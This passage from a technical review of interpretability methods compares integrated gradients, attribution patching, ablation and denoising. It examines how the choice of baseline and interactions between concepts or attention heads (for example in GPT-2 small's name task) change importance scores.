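Dhawan then computed scores with IG and attribution patching, first with zero as the baseline and then with a baseline matched to the replacement. The table compares these scores with the true effects. A rank correlation of 1 means the score puts all 604 connections in the right order, and 0 means no relation. The last column gives the average number of the true top 20 connections that were also in the score's top 20; random guessing would find fewer than one.

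| Method | Baseline of the score | Actual replacement | Rank correlation, ordinary grating | Rank correlation, inverting grating | Top 20 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | Zero | Zero | 0.777 | 0.614 | 9.5 |
| IG | Zero | Held-out mean | 0.122 | 0.007 | 8.8 |
| IG | Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.565 | 0.385 | 10.1 |
| IG | Zero | Other clip | 0.218 | −0.061 | 9.1 |
| IG | Other clip | Other clip | 0.638 | 0.118 | 9.8 |
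| Attribution patching | Zero | Zero | 0.900 | 0.886 | 10.0 |
| Attribution patching | Zero | Held-out mean | 0.190 | 0.062 | 9.7 |
| Attribution patching | Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.884 | 0.860 | 13.1 |
| Attribution patching | Zero | Other clip | 0.279 | −0.033 | 9.6 |
| Attribution patching | Other clip | Other clip | 0.813 | 0.762 | 11.4 |

With matched baselines, attribution patching ranks the connections well. Scores computed with a zero baseline correlate at about 0.9 with the effect of removing the current, but they barely predict the effect of replacing it with its mean. This is probably because many connections carry a steady current, which setting the current to zero removes and replacing it with the mean preserves. The problem also affects connections that matter. When Dhawan restricted the comparison for the held-out mean to connections with large effects, the correlation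 was only 0.132 with the zero baseline, compared with 0.783 with the matched one.

For attribution patching on concepts, matching the baseline takes almost no extra computation, because the slope at the actual activation stays the same and is just multiplied by $c_i - t_i$ instead of $c_i$. IG requires new gradients because changing the baseline changes the integration path.

Matching the baseline helped IG less. IG's path changes all 604 connections together, whereas the true effects were measured by replacing one connection at a time, so even a matched IG score measures a different quantity. Numerical error is probably not the main cause, because with the held-out mean as the baseline, the sum of the IG scores typically differed from its expected total by only about 0.6% of the original output. The comparison is a fair test of how well IG predicts the effects of single replacements, but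 not of how well it divides up the joint effect.

Dhawan concludes that the methods pick out the important connections under any baseline, but that the sizes of their scores are meaningful only for the matching intervention. The first claim seems too strong, since most versions found only about half of the top 20. Even with the held-out mean as a matched baseline, many important connections ranked far too low. Of the 400 places in the true top 20s (20 for each model and output), IG ranked 127 outside its own top 40, and attribution patching ranked 72 outside its own. A rank correlation tests only the order of the scores, so we can't confirm from the table that even the matched scores have the right magnitude.

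An unsuitable baseline also made the methods appear to miss mostly inhibitory connections, which reduce the activity of the receiving neuron. Dhawan had predicted this pattern, and at first 56% of IG's misses and 63% of attribution patching's were inhibitory. But the scores used zero as the baseline, while the true effects used each connection's average current on the clip under study. When both used the held-out mean, the figures were 44% and 50%, close to the 43–46% share of inhibitory connections in the true top 20s.

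The average from the same clip is also a flawed baseline because it carries information about the clip. Dhawan searched for small sets of connections that could reproduce the model's behaviour while every other connection carried its average current from the same clip. The search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. In 13 of those 16, the set contained no path from the light-sensing cells to the output, so the inserted averages must have supplied the information about the motion. Ablating "medicine" to its average over the tokens of the same medical text would be a similar mistake because that average is still high, so a mean baseline should come from other inputs.

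### Why image rankings hardly move

In the tests in *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024), the baseline hardly matters, which at first seems to contradict these results. *Visual-TCAV* scores concepts in image classifiers by applying IG to a layer's activations, with zero as the baseline. It keeps only the positive IG values, rescales them to make scores comparable, and then weights them by how closely each channel matches the concept and by where in the image the concept appears. The final score lies between 0 and 1.

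De Santis and colleagues tested the choice of a zero baseline by recomputing the scores with two others: the mean activation over random images, and random noise with matching statistics. They used three networks, seven layers in each, and five pairs of concept and class, such as "striped" and zebra, with 200 images per pair. The rank correlation with the zero-baseline scores averaged 0.980 to 0.988 for the mean baseline and 0.969 to 0.980 for noise, depending on the network. The average change in score rose with depth, from 0.005 in the earliest layer to 0.027 in the last for the mean baseline, and from 0.008 to 0.047 for noise. They conclude that the scores are largely robust to the choice of baseline, provided it is reasonable.

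The correlations, however, compare the order of images for one concept. For an additive label, changing the fixed baseline shifts every image's score by the same amount, so the order stays the same. In the example above, moving from zero to the mean lowers every score for the first concept by 0.8 and leaves the rank correlation at exactly 1, even though the first concept now scores lower than the second on that input. We would therefore expect a correlation near 0.98 from a nearly additive read-out, whether or not the baseline affects which concept scores highest. The channel weights and the map of the concept's location also don't depend on the IG baseline, which makes the scores even more stable.

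The test also measures agreement with the zero baseline, which may be a poor choice. The test supports using these scores to find the images in which a concept matters most. The fly model's correlations are more relevant to comparing concepts within one image, because they compare different components of the same network.

### A baseline the model was trained on

Training may never have given the model a reason to treat zero, the mean or random noise as the absence of information. Madsen and colleagues avoid this problem for input tokens by using the embedding of a special mask token (the vector that represents it at the input) as the baseline for IG. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learned to reconstruct text in which this token replaced anywhere from none to all of the words. They argue that the mask's embedding has therefore become a learned signal for "no information at this position".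 A model that only learned to predict the next word has no such signal, and it never learned to interpret a zero vector or a padding token.

This is a good argument for the endpoint, but not for the rest of the path. In training, each position held either a real token or the mask, never a vector between them, so the intermediate points are as artificial as on any other IG path. Madsen and colleagues describe the path as running through states the model was trained on, but that isn't true of these points.

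One version of integrated gradients moves the embedding of one token from the mask embedding to its actual value. If the other tokens stay fixed, replacing that token with the mask gives the same score in one extra run, and both endpoints are kinds of input used in training.

Masking a token removes everything it conveyed, so patching in the hidden-layer activation from the masked prompt doesn't provide a baseline for a single concept. Masking "nurse", for example, removes the concept of medicine and also the information that the sentence is about a person.

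Steerling-8B does have something similar for concepts. Just before its output layer, the model represents each labelled concept by a number between 0 and 1. Training pushes this number towards 0 when a passage is labelled as lacking the concept, so the model learns to use zero to represent the concept's absence. Because the output layer is linear, ablation and IG with a zero baseline both give the same contributions that Madsen and colleagues read off directly.

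In an ordinary model, nothing in training gives zero this meaning for a concept direction. Madsen and colleagues require edits to a concept to stay within the range of values that the model produces or that occurred in training. An analyst can check the first condition in any model by recording the coefficient over many inputs and seeing whether the proposed baseline falls among the recorded values. If the coefficient runs from 5 to 7 on real text, zero fails this check. The mean usually passes, unless the values form two separate groups with a gap between them.

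## Labels that depend on several concepts jointly

When concepts interact, the three methods give different importance scores even if they share a baseline. For example, suppose the output $f(a, b)$ depends on two concepts, whose coefficients $a$ and $b$ are each 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The input $(1, 1)$ contains both concepts, and the baseline $(0, 0)$ contains neither.

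### AND, OR and XOR

Some labels apply only when both concepts are present. Sarcasm, for example, may require both praise and an unpleasant event. The simplest polynomial for such a label is $ab$, which is logical AND. Other labels apply when at least one concept is present, as when either "nurse" or "hospital" marks a text as medical. This is OR, written $a + b - ab$. XOR, written $a + b - 2ab$, is 1 when exactly one concept is present, as with negation in film reviews. If $a$ is 1 for "bad" and 0 for "good", and $b$ is 1 when "not" precedes the word, then the label "negative" is 1 for "bad" and "not good" and 0 for "good" and "not bad".

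Ablation sets $a$ to 0 and leaves $b$ at 1, so its score is $f(1,1) - f(0,1)$. Noising gives the same score here because the contrasting input is the baseline. Denoising inserts $a$ into the run with neither concept, which gives $f(1,0) - f(0,0)$. IG raises both coefficients together, so both equal $t$ at position $t$ on the path, and averages the slope with respect to $a$. That slope is $t$ for AND, $1 - t$ for OR and $1 - 2t$ for XOR. The table gives the score for $a$, which always equals the score for $b$.

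| Label | Polynomial | IG | Ablation (noising) | Denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | $ab$ | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | $a + b - ab$ | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR | $a + b - 2ab$ | 0 | −1 | 1 |

IG gives each concept 1/2 for both AND and OR, so its scores can't show whether the label needs both concepts or only one. For XOR, it gives both concepts zero, as it would if the label ignored them. Ablation gives −1 for XOR because changing "not bad" to "not good" makes the review negative.

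The pattern follows from the general polynomial $f = k + pa + qb + rab$, where $r$ is the interaction. The scores for $a$ are

$$\text{denoising} = (k + p) - k = p,$$
$$\text{ablation} = (k + p + q + r) - (k + q) = p + r,$$
$$\text{IG} = \int_0^1 (p + rt)\,dt = p + \tfrac{r}{2}.$$

Denoising therefore leaves out the interaction, ablation includes all of it, and IG is the average of the two. The Shapley value is also $p + r/2$, because switching on $a$ adds $p$ if $a$ comes first and $p + r$ if it comes second.

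A search that uses only one kind of patching can miss half of a joint effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes this failure in a greedy search, which tests components one at a time, when it uses denoising on an AND of $a$ and $b$. Restoring $a$ changes nothing, so the search marks it as irrelevant and leaves the restored value in place. Restoring $b$ then brings the output back, so the search keeps only $b$. If it had started with $b$, it would have kept only $a$. Noising has the same problem with an OR, because either concept alone is enough to preserve the output.

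### Where the average fails

The formulas for ablation and denoising hold for any function of two such concepts, because $k$, $p$, $q$ and $r$ can match any four outputs. The IG formula also assumes that the polynomial matches the read-out between those four points. If the read-out is $a^2b$ instead of $ab$, the four outputs stay the same, so ablation still gives each concept 1 and denoising still gives each 0. But the slope along the path is $2t^2$ for $a$ and $t^2$ for $b$, so IG gives $a$ 2/3 and $b$ 1/3.

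Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, show that IG always divides a product in proportion to the exponents, whereas Shapley divides it equally. For $a^{100}b$, IG gives $a$ 100/101 of the credit. They consider this fairer than an equal split because it reflects how the function works. Their argument is good for a coefficient that varies continuously, because doubling $a$ quadruples $a^2b$ while doubling $b$ only doubles it. It is weak for a concept that is always 0 or 1, because $a^2$ and $a$ are then equal on every real input, and the exponent matters only for activations that no input produces.

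Uneven splits also occur with the ReLU units found in real networks. The unit $\text{ReLU}(2a + b - 2)$ computes AND, since it outputs 1 at $(1,1)$ and 0 at the other three points. Along the path, the ReLU's argument is $3t - 2$, which is positive only in the last third. In that third, the slope is 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, so IG again gives 2/3 to $a$ and 1/3 to $b$.

The averaging rule also fails when three concepts have a joint effect. For $abc$ with all three present, ablation gives each concept 1 and denoising gives each 0, but IG gives each 1/3 rather than the average, 1/2. With more than two concepts, a polynomial read-out follows the rule if it contains only single concepts and products of two different concepts.

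### How the coding moves the baseline

If we code an absent concept as −1 instead of 0, XOR becomes $-ab$, which is 1 when the two concepts differ and −1 when they match. With the baseline still at $(0, 0)$, the output is −1 at the input and 0 at the baseline. IG gives each concept −1/2 (half the output), ablation gives each −1 (all of it), and denoising gives each 0, which is the same pattern of scores as for AND.

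The scores change because zero is now halfway between absent and present instead of at absence. This midpoint is the dataset mean if half the inputs have the concept. With the baseline at $(-1, -1)$, the scores for IG, ablation and denoising are 0, −2 and 2. These are double the original XOR scores because the output now ranges over two units instead of one. An analyst who subtracts the dataset mean from every activation and then ablates to zero has made the same change of baseline, perhaps without noticing.

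### Reversed rankings and totals that are too large

When concepts interact, IG and ablation can rank them in opposite orders. For $f = 0.6c + ab$, with all three concepts present and a baseline of zero, IG gives $c$ a score of 0.6 and gives $a$ and $b$ 0.5 each, so $c$ ranks first. Ablation also gives $c$ 0.6, but it gives $a$ and $b$ 1 each, so $c$ ranks last. The order reverses like this whenever the weight on $c$ is between 0.5 and 1.

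Both rankings are correct. The concept $c$ has the largest share of the output of 1.6, but removing either $a$ or $b$ lowers the output more than removing $c$. *Shapley Sets* (2023) uses a similar example, $X_1 + 2X_2X_3$, in which the features are independent with means of zero and the input is $(1,1,1)$. Shapley values give every feature the same score, although changing $X_2$ or $X_3$ has twice the effect of changing $X_1$. The paper proposes giving $X_2$ and $X_3$ one score as a group. In the first example, $a$ and $b$ would then share a score of 1, and $c$ would keep its 0.6. These scores add up to the output and rank the larger effect first, but $a$ has no separate score.

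The ablation scores in that example add up to 2.6, one more than the output, because $a$ and $b$ each get full credit for their joint effect. If a label needs $k$ concepts at once, removing any one of them lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the ablation scores add up to $k$ times the output. The denoising scores add up to zero, because no concept has an effect alone. The IG scores add up to 1, because the slope for each concept is $t^{k-1}$, which averages $1/k$ over the path.

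*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) treats attribution methods as different ways of allocating individual and joint effects to inputs. In one of its examples, the score for "study room" is 3 if the scene contains a book, plus 2 if it contains a book, a desk and a lamp. With all three present, the output is 5. Ablation gives 5 to the book and 2 each to the desk and the lamp, for a total of 9. IG and Shapley both give $3\tfrac23$ to the book and $\tfrac23$ to each of the others, for a total of 5.

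Deng and colleagues require a faithful method to divide each joint effect exactly once among the concepts that produce it. IG and Shapley values meet this requirement, but single ablation does not. The requirement assumes that a score is a share of the output. An ablation score still gives the exact effect of that ablation, but it makes no sense to add such scores or convert them to percentages.

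Dividing an output into shares can hide large differences between the features' values. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), if a model multiplies $d$ independent features with means of zero, Shapley values give each feature $1/d$ of the output regardless of the feature's value. IG also splits such a product equally when the baseline is zero. If two coefficients are 0.1 and 10, their product is 1 and each gets 1/2, even though one is a hundred times larger.

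### Cancellation over a dataset

Interaction is one reason signed scores cancel when averaged. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) calculates the average effect of switching on one input of a logic gate when the inputs are independent and each is 1 with probability $p$. The effect is $1 - p$ for OR and $|1 - 2p|$ for XOR. For XOR, switching on input $a$ adds 1 to the output when the other input, $b$, is 0 and subtracts 1 when $b$ is 1, so the average is $(1 - p) - p = 1 - 2p$ before taking the absolute value.

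If a tenth of the reviews contain "not", switching from "good" to "bad" changes the negative score by 0.8 on average. If half contain it, the average is zero, even though the switch changes the label of every review, and taking the absolute value after averaging still gives zero. Averaging the absolute effects gives 1 in both cases, but does not show that the direction of the effect depends on "not". Averaging separately shows this, giving −1 for reviews with "not" and 1 for reviews without it.

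Whether IG scores average to zero depends on the baseline. Suppose the four combinations of $a$ and $b$ are equally common and the baseline is $(0,0)$. The ablation score for $a$ is 1 when only $a$ is present, −1 when both are, and 0 otherwise, so it averages zero. The IG score is 1 when only $a$ is present and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1/4. By completeness, the average IG scores for $a$ and $b$ must add up to the average output, 1/2. With the −1 and 1 coding and a baseline at the mean, the average output equals the baseline output. The IG score for $a$ is then 1/2 on half the inputs and −1/2 on the rest, so it also averages zero.

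### Scoring pairs with Integrated Hessians

One way to avoid hiding interactions is to give each pair of concepts its own score. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, proposed a method called Integrated Hessians, which applies IG to itself. The IG score of one feature is a function of all the features, so a second application of IG can divide that score among them. The method was designed for input features, but the same formula works for concept coefficients. For two different concepts $i$ and $j$, the result is

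$$\Gamma_{ij} = (c_i - c_i')(c_j - c_j') \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial c_i\, \partial c_j}\big(c' + \alpha\beta(c - c')\big)\, d\alpha\, d\beta.$$

The second derivative measures how the slope for one concept changes as the other increases, so it is zero if the two do not interact. Each concept also gets a main effect, $\Gamma_{ii}$, which is its IG score minus its pair scores. The main effects and pair scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, counting each pair in both orders.

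Janizek and colleagues demonstrate the method on a small network that computes XOR. IG gives identical scores to the input with neither feature and the input with both. Integrated Hessians distinguishes them because it assigns a negative interaction when both features are present. We can check this with the polynomial. The IG score for $a$ is $a - ab$, and applying IG again assigns $-ab/2$ to $b$ and leaves $a - ab/2$ with $a$. At $(1,1)$, each concept has a main effect of 1/2, and the pair has a score of −1/2 in each order. The total is zero, as it should be, because the positive main effects cancel the negative interaction.

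The sizes of these scores are harder to defend. In $a + b - 2ab$, each concept adds 1 by itself and the interaction is −2, but Integrated Hessians reports main effects of 1/2 and a total pair score of −1, because it counts half of the interaction as main effects. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) makes the same criticism with $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$. When both features are 1 and the baseline is zero, the method gives main effects of 10/9 for $x_1$ and 4/9 for $x_2$, and a pair score of 4/9. Since $x_2$ has no effect by itself, its main effect should be zero and the pair score should be 1.

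Integrated Hessians also needs a change to the network. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere and the method would find no interactions. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth curve, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta x})$, without retraining. With a larger $\beta$, the smoothed network follows the original more closely, but approximating the integral takes more points. For a network with one layer, their bound on the number of points grows with $\beta^2$.

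The researchers tested Integrated Hessians on simulated data with ten features, where the label was a weighted sum of 20 pairwise interactions. They removed the interactions that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how fast its error grew. According to the paper's text, Integrated Hessians beat four other methods on all five types of interaction. But according to the caption for one type, it beat all of them except a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index, which takes much more computation. With 500 features, that version would have needed an estimated 1,000 hours. The experiment is evidence that Integrated Hessians finds the important pairs, but it does not test whether the scores are the right size.

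### Rules for larger groups

The leak is avoidable, because a joint effect has a natural definition for any number of concepts. Let $f(T)$ be the output when the concepts in a set $T$ have their actual values and all the others are at the baseline. The joint effect of a group $S$ is

$$\Phi_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |T|} f(T),$$

where $|S|$ is the number of concepts in the group. For a pair, this is the interaction $r$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that this is the only full account of interactions that meets four conditions. The effects must add up to the change in output, a group containing an irrelevant concept must get zero, and so must a group whose concepts have no effect while everything else is at the baseline. Finally, adding a function with no joint effect for a group must not change that group's score.

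Scoring every group of concepts is rarely practical, since 20 concepts form over a million groups. An analyst who wants scores only for single concepts and pairs must decide what to do with the joint effects of three or more. The table shows how four rules divide the output of $ab$ and of $a^2bc$ when every concept is 1 and the baseline is zero. Each pair's score in the table combines both orders, such as $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$.

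| Rule | Division of $ab$ | Division of $a^2bc$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | Pair 1 | Each pair 1/3 |
| Sum of Powers | Pair 1 | $ab$ and $ac$ 3/8 each, $bc$ 1/4 |
| Integrated Hessians | Pair 1/2, each concept 1/4 | $ab$ and $ac$ 1/4 each, $bc$ 1/8, $a$ 1/4, $b$ and $c$ 1/16 each |
| Augmented Integrated Hessians | Pair 1 | Same as Integrated Hessians |

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) introduced the Shapley-Taylor rule, which uses only the outputs $f(T)$ and therefore ignores exponents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose Sum of Powers, which accounts for exponents, and an augmented version of Integrated Hessians, which keeps the joint effects of pairs out of the scores for single concepts.

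*Faith-Shap* (2022) points out that the usual axioms determine a unique rule for scoring single features but not for scoring interactions. It criticises Shapley-Taylor for putting too much weight on the largest groups it scores. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn see this weighting as an advantage for someone looking for strong interactions of one particular size, but recommend a rule like Integrated Hessians for someone interested in interactions of every size up to a limit.

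*How does this interaction affect me?* argues against using the interaction as a pair's score. Suppose "bad" and "awful" each lower a sentiment score by 2 when alone but lower it by only 3 together. The interaction is $-3 + 2 + 2 = 1$, so two negative words get a positive score as a pair. The paper instead scores the pair by its whole effect, −3. This is easier to read, though the value of 1 correctly shows that the second word lowers the score by less than it would alone. Whole effects add up to the total change in output only if the groups do not overlap, so the method merges any groups that do. With $ab + bc + cd$, all four concepts end up in one group whose score is the entire change in output.

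### Whether the split is only a convention

The product $ab$ does not determine how much of the output to attribute to $a$. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 account for the whole output, and so do two equal shares. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) illustrates this with $3x_1x_2$, where the influence of $x_1$ has no definite value until we fix $x_2$ or average over it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* adds that the Shapley value is unique only under its full set of axioms, and dropping any one of them allows other rules. Sarpong and Commey's survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), concludes that asking which method is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

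One reply is that a convention can have good reasons behind it. Swapping $a$ and $b$ leaves $ab$ unchanged, so nothing in the function justifies an unequal split. Using one rule throughout also makes scores comparable between inputs. This reply is persuasive for $ab$ when both concepts start from the same baseline. It doesn't help with $a^2b$, where one can reasonably defend either an equal split or a 2/3 to 1/3 split.

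The objection is weaker against ablation and denoising, because neither divides the interaction effect between the concepts. Each score is the difference between two outputs that the network actually gives. Apart from the baseline, the only choice is whether to measure the effect of $a$ with $b$ present or absent, and reporting both scores removes the need to choose. For two concepts, the scores differ by exactly $r$, so two extra runs of the read-out are enough to detect the interaction.

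With more than two concepts, the gap between the ablation and denoising scores for $a$ is the sum of all the joint effects that involve $a$. These effects can cancel, so the two scores can agree even when the effect of $a$ depends on other concepts. For $f = a + ab - ac$, with all three concepts present and a baseline of zero, both methods give $a$ a score of 1. But removing $a$ lowers the output by 2 if only $b$ is also present, and doesn't change it if only $c$ is.

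## Interactions measured inside trained models

In the two-concept examples, the gap between the noising and denoising scores was the interaction. Several papers from 2026 measure such gaps in trained networks, though most study attention heads rather than concept directions. An attention head is a part of a transformer layer that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. The vector it writes into the residual stream may carry several concepts at once.

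### The name task

The best-studied case is again GPT-2 small on the name task, called indirect object identification. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the output measured is how strongly the model favors "Mary", the right answer, over "John".

Earlier research assigned 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads to a circuit, a set of components that together carry out the task. Nine heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Four S-inhibition heads use this signal to steer later heads away from "John". Three name movers then attend to "Mary" and write it to the output, while two negative name movers push towards the wrong name. The remaining eight are backup name movers, most of which do little in the intact model. The researchers found the backups only by disabling the three name movers and checking which other heads then affected the margin.

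### Splitting a patching score in two

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out what a patching score contains when the rest of the model also differs between the two inputs. Let $m$ be the vector a head writes on the original prompt, and $m'$ the vector it writes on the contrasting one. Let $s$ and $s'$ be everything else in the residual stream at that point, including the contributions of earlier layers and of the other heads in the same layer. The later layers compute the output $g$ from the sum, so

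$$\text{noising} = g(s + m) - g(s + m'),$$
$$\text{denoising} = g(s' + m) - g(s' + m').$$

The two scores differ only in whether the rest of the stream comes from the original prompt or the contrasting one. Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction between the head and the rest of the stream,

$$I = g(s + m) - g(s + m') - g(s' + m) + g(s' + m').$$

Vaidyanathan and colleagues take their terms from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In those terms, the denoising score is the pure indirect effect, and the noising score is the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. The interaction can arise for any attention head in a transformer because the residual stream always carries information around the head.

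Denoising and noising are algebraically symmetric. If we swap which prompt we call the original, the two scores trade places with their signs reversed, and the interaction stays the same. Each score measures the head's effect in only one context, so the word "pure" is misleading if it implies that denoising isolates the head and noising does not.

### When the interaction vanishes

The size of the interaction depends on how far the head's output moves between the prompts, how far the rest of the stream moves, and how strongly the read-out curves. Write $\delta_m = m - m'$ and $\delta_s = s - s'$, and let

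$$z(\alpha, \beta) = s' + m' + \alpha\,\delta_m + \beta\,\delta_s$$

for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0 and 1. These points fill a parallelogram whose corners are the four activations above. Denoising is the change in output as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1 with $\beta = 0$, and noising is the same change with $\beta = 1$. Each change is the integral of the slope along $\delta_m$, so the interaction is

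$$I = \int_0^1 \delta_m^\top \big[\nabla g(z(\alpha, 1)) - \nabla g(z(\alpha, 0))\big]\, d\alpha.$$

The bracket is the change in the gradient as $\beta$ goes from 0 to 1. Writing this change as an integral too gives

$$I = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \delta_m^\top\, \nabla^2 g(z(\alpha, \beta))\, \delta_s \, d\beta\, d\alpha = \delta_m^\top \bar H\, \delta_s,$$

where $\nabla^2 g$ is the matrix of second derivatives and $\bar H$ is its average over the parallelogram. It follows that

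$$|I| \le \lVert \delta_m \rVert\, \lVert \delta_s \rVert\, \max \lVert \nabla^2 g \rVert,$$

with the maximum taken over the same parallelogram.

The interaction is therefore zero if the head writes the same vector on both prompts, or if nothing else in the stream changes. It is also zero if the effects of the two movements add, which they always do for an affine read-out and can for a curved one. Suppose the head moves the activation from $(0,0)$ by $(1, 0)$ and the rest of the stream moves it by $(0, 2)$. For $g(z) = z_1 z_2$, the output is 2 with both movements and 0 otherwise, so the interaction is 2. For $g(z) = z_1^2 + z_2^2$, the head's movement adds 1 to the output whether or not the rest of the stream changes, so the interaction is 0.

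The derivation requires a read-out with continuous second derivatives. The activation functions and normalisation layers in most current language models have these, but ReLU units do not. The formula with four outputs does not require them, so four runs of the model are enough to measure $I$.

In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched output of six heads from its original value to its contrasting value. The size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as the formula predicts when the average curvature stays about the same.

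### How far the two rankings disagree

They then ranked every head twice, by average noising score and by average denoising score, using exact patching rather than attribution patching. The table gives the rank correlation between the two lists in GPT-2 small. In the year task, the model should complete a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

| Task | Change in the contrasting prompt | Rank correlation |
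|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word switches between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Name task | The two names swap | 0.919 |
| Year task | The starting year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| Name task | New names replace all the old ones, and none repeats | 0.509 |

The correlation was lower still in some larger models, at 0.15 for the name task with new names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL.

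Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the two prompts are. This explanation fits the two versions of the name task well, but it fits the year task less well because those prompts differ in only one number. Similarity in wording therefore does not reliably predict how far the activations move.

A rank correlation over all heads can also exaggerate the disagreement, because most heads hardly affect the name task and tiny differences are enough to reorder them. But some of the heads with the largest effects change rank too, as the scores for the name task with new names show. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9.

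| Head | Role | Denoising | Interaction | Noising | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L5H5 | Detects the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

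L9H9 has the largest effect of any head when it is the only one with its original output. In the original run, the rest of the model compensates for most of its loss, so its noising score is only $2.575 - 2.281 = 0.294$ logits. L9H6 has a negative noising score, although it helps the right answer when it is the only head with its original output.

L5H5 shows the reverse. The contrasting prompt contains no repeated name, so restoring this head alone has almost no effect, but in the original run the later heads depend on it. The top 26 heads by noising would include all nine heads that detect the repetition, while the top 26 by denoising would include only one of them, L5H5. Averaging the two scores, as IG does for a simple product, would give L9H9 about 1.43 and L5H5 about 0.55. These averages would not show that L9H9 matters mostly on its own and L5H5 mostly in combination with other heads.

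These are averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising score across pairs exceeds the size of its average. The averages are precise, but they are poor predictors of the score for any particular sentence.

### Why compiled models hide the problem

To test a method for finding circuits, researchers need a model whose circuit they already know. Tracr can produce one by converting a written program directly into transformer weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions in 129 Tracr models. In 99 of them, the interaction was below $10^{-5}$ for every component and every pair of inputs they tested. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching the component changed the output.

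Tracr stores each variable of the program in its own subspace of the residual stream, perpendicular to the others, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching one variable can interact with the rest of the input only if a later operation combines that variable with another that has also changed, for example by comparing two counts. Otherwise the effects are additive, so noising and denoising give the same results, and a method that uses either can recover the known circuit. Success on Tracr models is therefore weak evidence that the method would find heads L9H9 and L5H5 in GPT-2.

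### Removing groups of heads

Single scores can also fail to predict what happens when we patch several components together. Let $D(A)$ be the drop in the margin from patching a set $A$ into the original run. For two components, the excess damage is

$$X(A, B) = D(A \cup B) - D(A) - D(B).$$

For a larger set, the total drop is the sum of the single drops plus an excess term for every pair, triple and larger group in it. The excess has the opposite sign to the interaction in the AND and OR examples. It is negative when both components are necessary, because losing one already ruins the result, and positive when either is sufficient alone.

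In the name task, replacing the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with their values from the contrasting prompt lowers the margin by 4.75 logits, while replacing all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. Replacing just the circuit heads lowers the margin more on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few odd sentences do not explain the difference in averages. Replacing the other 118 heads lowers the margin by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been replaced. The excess damage between the two groups is therefore $-1.08 - 1.44 = -2.52$.

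Measuring heads in pairs shows which ones depend on each other. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that detects the repeated name have negative excess damage, as we would expect if one passes its result to the other. Pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have positive excess damage. For example, removing S-inhibition head L8H6 halves the harm that L10H7 does, from 1.25 to 0.62 logits. The repeated-name detectors and the negative name movers both have a positive interaction with the rest of the model, so the single-head measure can't distinguish these two relationships.

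A head's interaction is also an unreliable way to tell whether it is a backup. Four backup heads that behave like name movers have negative interactions. Removing all three name movers changes the effect of three of these heads by no more than 0.02 logits, although a negative interaction might suggest that they take over when the name movers fail. The effect of L10H2, whose interaction is only −0.07, rises from 0.05 to 0.31. L11H2 has an interaction near zero, yet it changes from harming the right answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

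MLPs, like attention heads, can be redundant with each other. In the year task, removing the layer 1 MLP lowers the model's preference for correct years by 0.374, and removing the layer 2 MLP lowers it by 0.517. Removing both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects.

### Looking for backups after a removal

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose a direct way to look for backup heads. The analyst chooses a primary set of heads, here the three name movers. The method then ablates each other head twice, once in the intact model and once with the primary set removed, and scores the head by how much the effect grows. The effect is the variance of the change in logits across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by the probability the intact model gives it, so the method needs neither the right answer nor a gradient.

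A small example explains why the second measurement is needed. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 after its removal, let $b$ be 1 when the backup is present, and let the output be

$$g = q + (1 - q)\,b.$$

When $q = 1$, the output is 1 regardless of the backup head $b$, so the ablation score and slope for $b$ are both zero, as they would be for a head with no connection to the output. When $q = 0$, ablating the backup lowers the output from 1 to 0. Gong and colleagues prove that a score based only on a component's activation, slope and single-ablation effect in the intact model cannot distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

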